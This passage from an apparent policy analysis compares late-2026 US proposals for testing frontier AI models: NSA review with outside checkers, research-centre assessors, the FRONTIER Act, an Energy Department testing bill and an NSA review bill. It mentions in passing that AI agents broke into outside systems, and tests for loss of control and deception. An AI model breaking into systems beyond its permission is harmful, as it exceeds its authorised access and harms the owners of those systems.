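With **outside checking**, the NSA keeps the test and the decision, but someone who doesn't answer to its director can see the test, repeat parts of it and report on it. Suppose the threshold is 30 successes on 100 classified tasks, and an unreleased model succeeds at 29, with two of the other runs crashing. The NSA would like the model a month early, so it has a reason to count one of the crashes as a success. An outsider with a security clearance could settle the result by repeating the two crashed runs, which wouldn't require a laboratory as big as the NSA's.

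Checking does take time. In the calculation above, the public's expected loss from releasing a model with a 5% chance of harm is 4 more than its loss from holding the model (5 minus 1). If holding a model for 30 days is a loss of 1, another ten days of checking adds about 0.33. The check is worth the delay if it prevents such a mistake at least once in every 12 reviews. No agency has published how often its first answer is wrong, so we can't tell whether a real checker would manage that. Two teams can also work at the same time, and an auditor who examines last year's decisions delays nobody.

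Some checks on the reviewers don't require a second team and would reveal little to an adversary. De Mooy wanted the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. A developer would get written reasons, with secrets removed, and could appeal to a different authority. Reviewers who failed to report would have to tell an inspector general or Congress.

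The drawback of outside testing is that the tester usually can't block a system. The Pentagon's weapons testing office, for example, has no veto, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was able to cut most of its staff.

### Cleared research centres as assessors

Liu's plan relies mostly on outside checking. She wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. The government pays these organisations to work on its problems, under agreements that restrict what they do for anyone else. Her examples are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

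The choice addresses several objections. The centres already have technical staff, secure buildings and Pentagon contracts, so Liu thinks the extra time and money would be manageable. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. She compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's security approval for cloud services, in which assessors examine a product and agencies decide whether to authorise it.

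Liu also argues that the centres have no stake in whether a model counts as covered, because developers don't fund them. That makes them independent of developers, but the Pentagon would choose them, and they already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might reasonably worry about its next contract. Congress could reduce the problem by having another department choose the assessor, or by having each assessment go to the intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time.

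In the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This half is easier to adopt because it requires no secret information and very little money.

The Federation of American Scientists published the plan on October 9, 2026. It has no legal force, but the administration could probably carry out most of it without waiting for Congress.

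### More power for the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. It would write the civilian centre, then called CAISI, into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Developers would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, and independent organisations overseen by the Commerce Department would audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The provision that provoked the most opposition would block state laws on model development for three years.

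The draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight committees, so the sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 of the resulting bills, and that none had reached the floor by September 17. Obernolte said the bills might be recombined for a vote in December.

One of those bills would give the centre its legal basis. The committee approved it unanimously on June 25, but with only $20 million a year, twice what Congress had given the centre and a fifth of the $100 million in the draft. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could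 hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, agreed that the funding should increase but wanted to settle the amount later.

The House Science Committee (2026) text would rename the centre as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST. A commerce secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. Obernolte had argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to start a new agency. That is a fair point, since the centre has had three names in three years.

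A legal basis would do less for the centre's independence. Rep. Trahan's office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* summarises the June draft, under which the commerce secretary would appoint the director and the centre's guidelines would be voluntary. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also supported giving the centre a legal basis but wanted it to concentrate on standards, "what NIST is really good at". Even a permanent, well-funded centre could leave the NSA's work unchecked if it only wrote standards.

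The sponsors put the stronger powers in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write rules, receive reports of serious incidents and license the outside verifiers, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Those verifiers would continually assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one still in development, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

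This would move a large part of the decision to a department that has no hackers. The Commerce Department does promote American exports, though, and in June it took two Anthropic models offline without publishing a test result. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the sponsors for creating the under secretary's office in a single line of the definitions while giving it 180 days to write several sets of rules. Redrafting could fix that. The verifiers' independence would be harder to secure, because auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to please them.

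The act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting it to block only state laws weaker than the federal one and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and that Politico reported Trahan might go ahead without him.

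Senators were working on something similar. In September, negotiators had a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters story.

### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the testing in the Energy Department instead. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the department 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests for loss of control, deception, threats to infrastructure and possible use as a weapon, a much wider remit than the NSA's.

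Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

Unlike a licensing system, the programme would require developers only to take part, and there would be no pass mark. If the department found that a model could help somebody attack a power station, the developer would get a formal report and could still release the model. The senators wanted to gather evidence before setting rules. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

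Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the computation threshold into the bill, and the energy secretary could change it only if Congress passed a resolution that became law. This matters for the argument about separation because no agency could quietly change the threshold to get a model it wanted. But Congress is slow, and the amount of computation is only a rough screen for danger.

The Energy Department's laboratories have the classified information needed to test AI models for nuclear risks, which the civilian centre lacks, but they aren't disinterested. According to the department's AI page, its Genesis Mission combines the laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI in one system to speed up research. The department also makes nuclear weapons. It has less obvious use than the NSA for a model that breaks into foreign networks, but a tester who depends on the same companies' models for research may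 not want to annoy them. The senators proposed classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible", a phrase a department could use to avoid outside assessors.

A narrower bill might suit the department better. The ATOMIC Act, from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, would have the department test large developers' models only for nuclear risks and report to Congress every year, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*.

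The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later its sponsors were still asking for a vote, citing that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before its six-week recess.

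### Giving the NSA a compulsory review

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat on the other side of this argument, introduced the American AI Security Act with the Republican Mike Lawler on November 10, 2026. Developers would have to show covered models to the NSA before releasing them or after changing them substantially. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check them for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

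Gottheimer argued that outside testers can help developers but don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about many private testing firms, but the argument is weak against Liu's research centres, which have clearances and would help the government decide without replacing it.

His bill would fix two faults in the executive order. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon and the NSA, rather than leaving them to the NSA alone, and a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline. But the NSA, the agency with the most use for a hacking model, would have a legal right to see every covered model first and much more power over its release. Congress would need to add an outside check to make that safe. In mid-November the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence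 committees.

| Job | Federation of American Scientists' plan | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary, as now | Compulsory, for the Energy Department | Compulsory assessments by licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Compulsory, for the NSA |
| Threshold | NSA, with outside assessors | Congress, by training computation | Commerce Department, through rules on safety plans | Commerce Department, with the Pentagon and NSA |
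| Decision | Federal agencies | No pass mark; developers must take part | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Developers generally follow the NSA's recommendations |
| Publication | NIST publishes criteria for trusted partners | Reports to developers and Congress | Developers publish safety plans | No duty reported |

Under all of these proposals, the agencies that use the models could still decide which ones to buy. The Pentagon could continue to test a model for its own purposes and buy it, regardless of what the safety testers had found.

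### The defence bill and the next Congress

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand addresses procurement instead. It covers companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would have to report how they protect their models from theft and sabotage, and warn the Pentagon within 72 hours of an acute danger to national security. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the Armed Services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

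Congress would therefore hear about some problems that the buyer might prefer to keep quiet. But *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) notes that the bill is about suppliers' security and that the guidance it calls for is voluntary. The bill doesn't require anyone outside the Pentagon to test models. The senators introduced it on September 29, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

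The annual defence authorisation bill is a natural place for such measures, because Congress passes one nearly every year. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version for 2027 by mid-October. The final text was still not settled on December 1. Lau and colleagues described lawmakers trying to add measures on exports of AI chips to China, but none on testing models.

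Any of the bills that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire with the old Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on the safety of frontier models, with some Republican support, but calls the scope and timing uncertain under a Republican president. With 56 senators, the Democrats will need at least four Republicans to get most bills to a vote. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.
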